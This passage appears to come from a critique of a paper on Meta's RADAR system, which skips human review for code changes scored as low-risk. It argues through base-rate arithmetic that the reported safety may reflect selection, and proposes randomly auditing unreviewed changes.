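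This selection can be strong. The paper's example of a useful score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 100,000 changes cause incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes include 60 of them and the other 90,000 include 40. The incident rate among unflagged changes is then less than a thirteenth of the rate among flagged ones, before anyone alters how they are reviewed. If removing human review doubled the incidents among unflagged changes, their rate would still be about a seventh of the flagged rate.

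Meta also relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and reports that safety did not get worse. However, other parts of the system changed during the rollout, and Adams and colleagues give no separate incident rates for before and after. To measure what human review adds, Meta could send a random sample of the changes that pass all three checks to human reviewers anyway. The faults they found would show what RADAR misses, and comparing later incidents from the reviewed and unreviewed changes would show how many failures the reviewers prevented.
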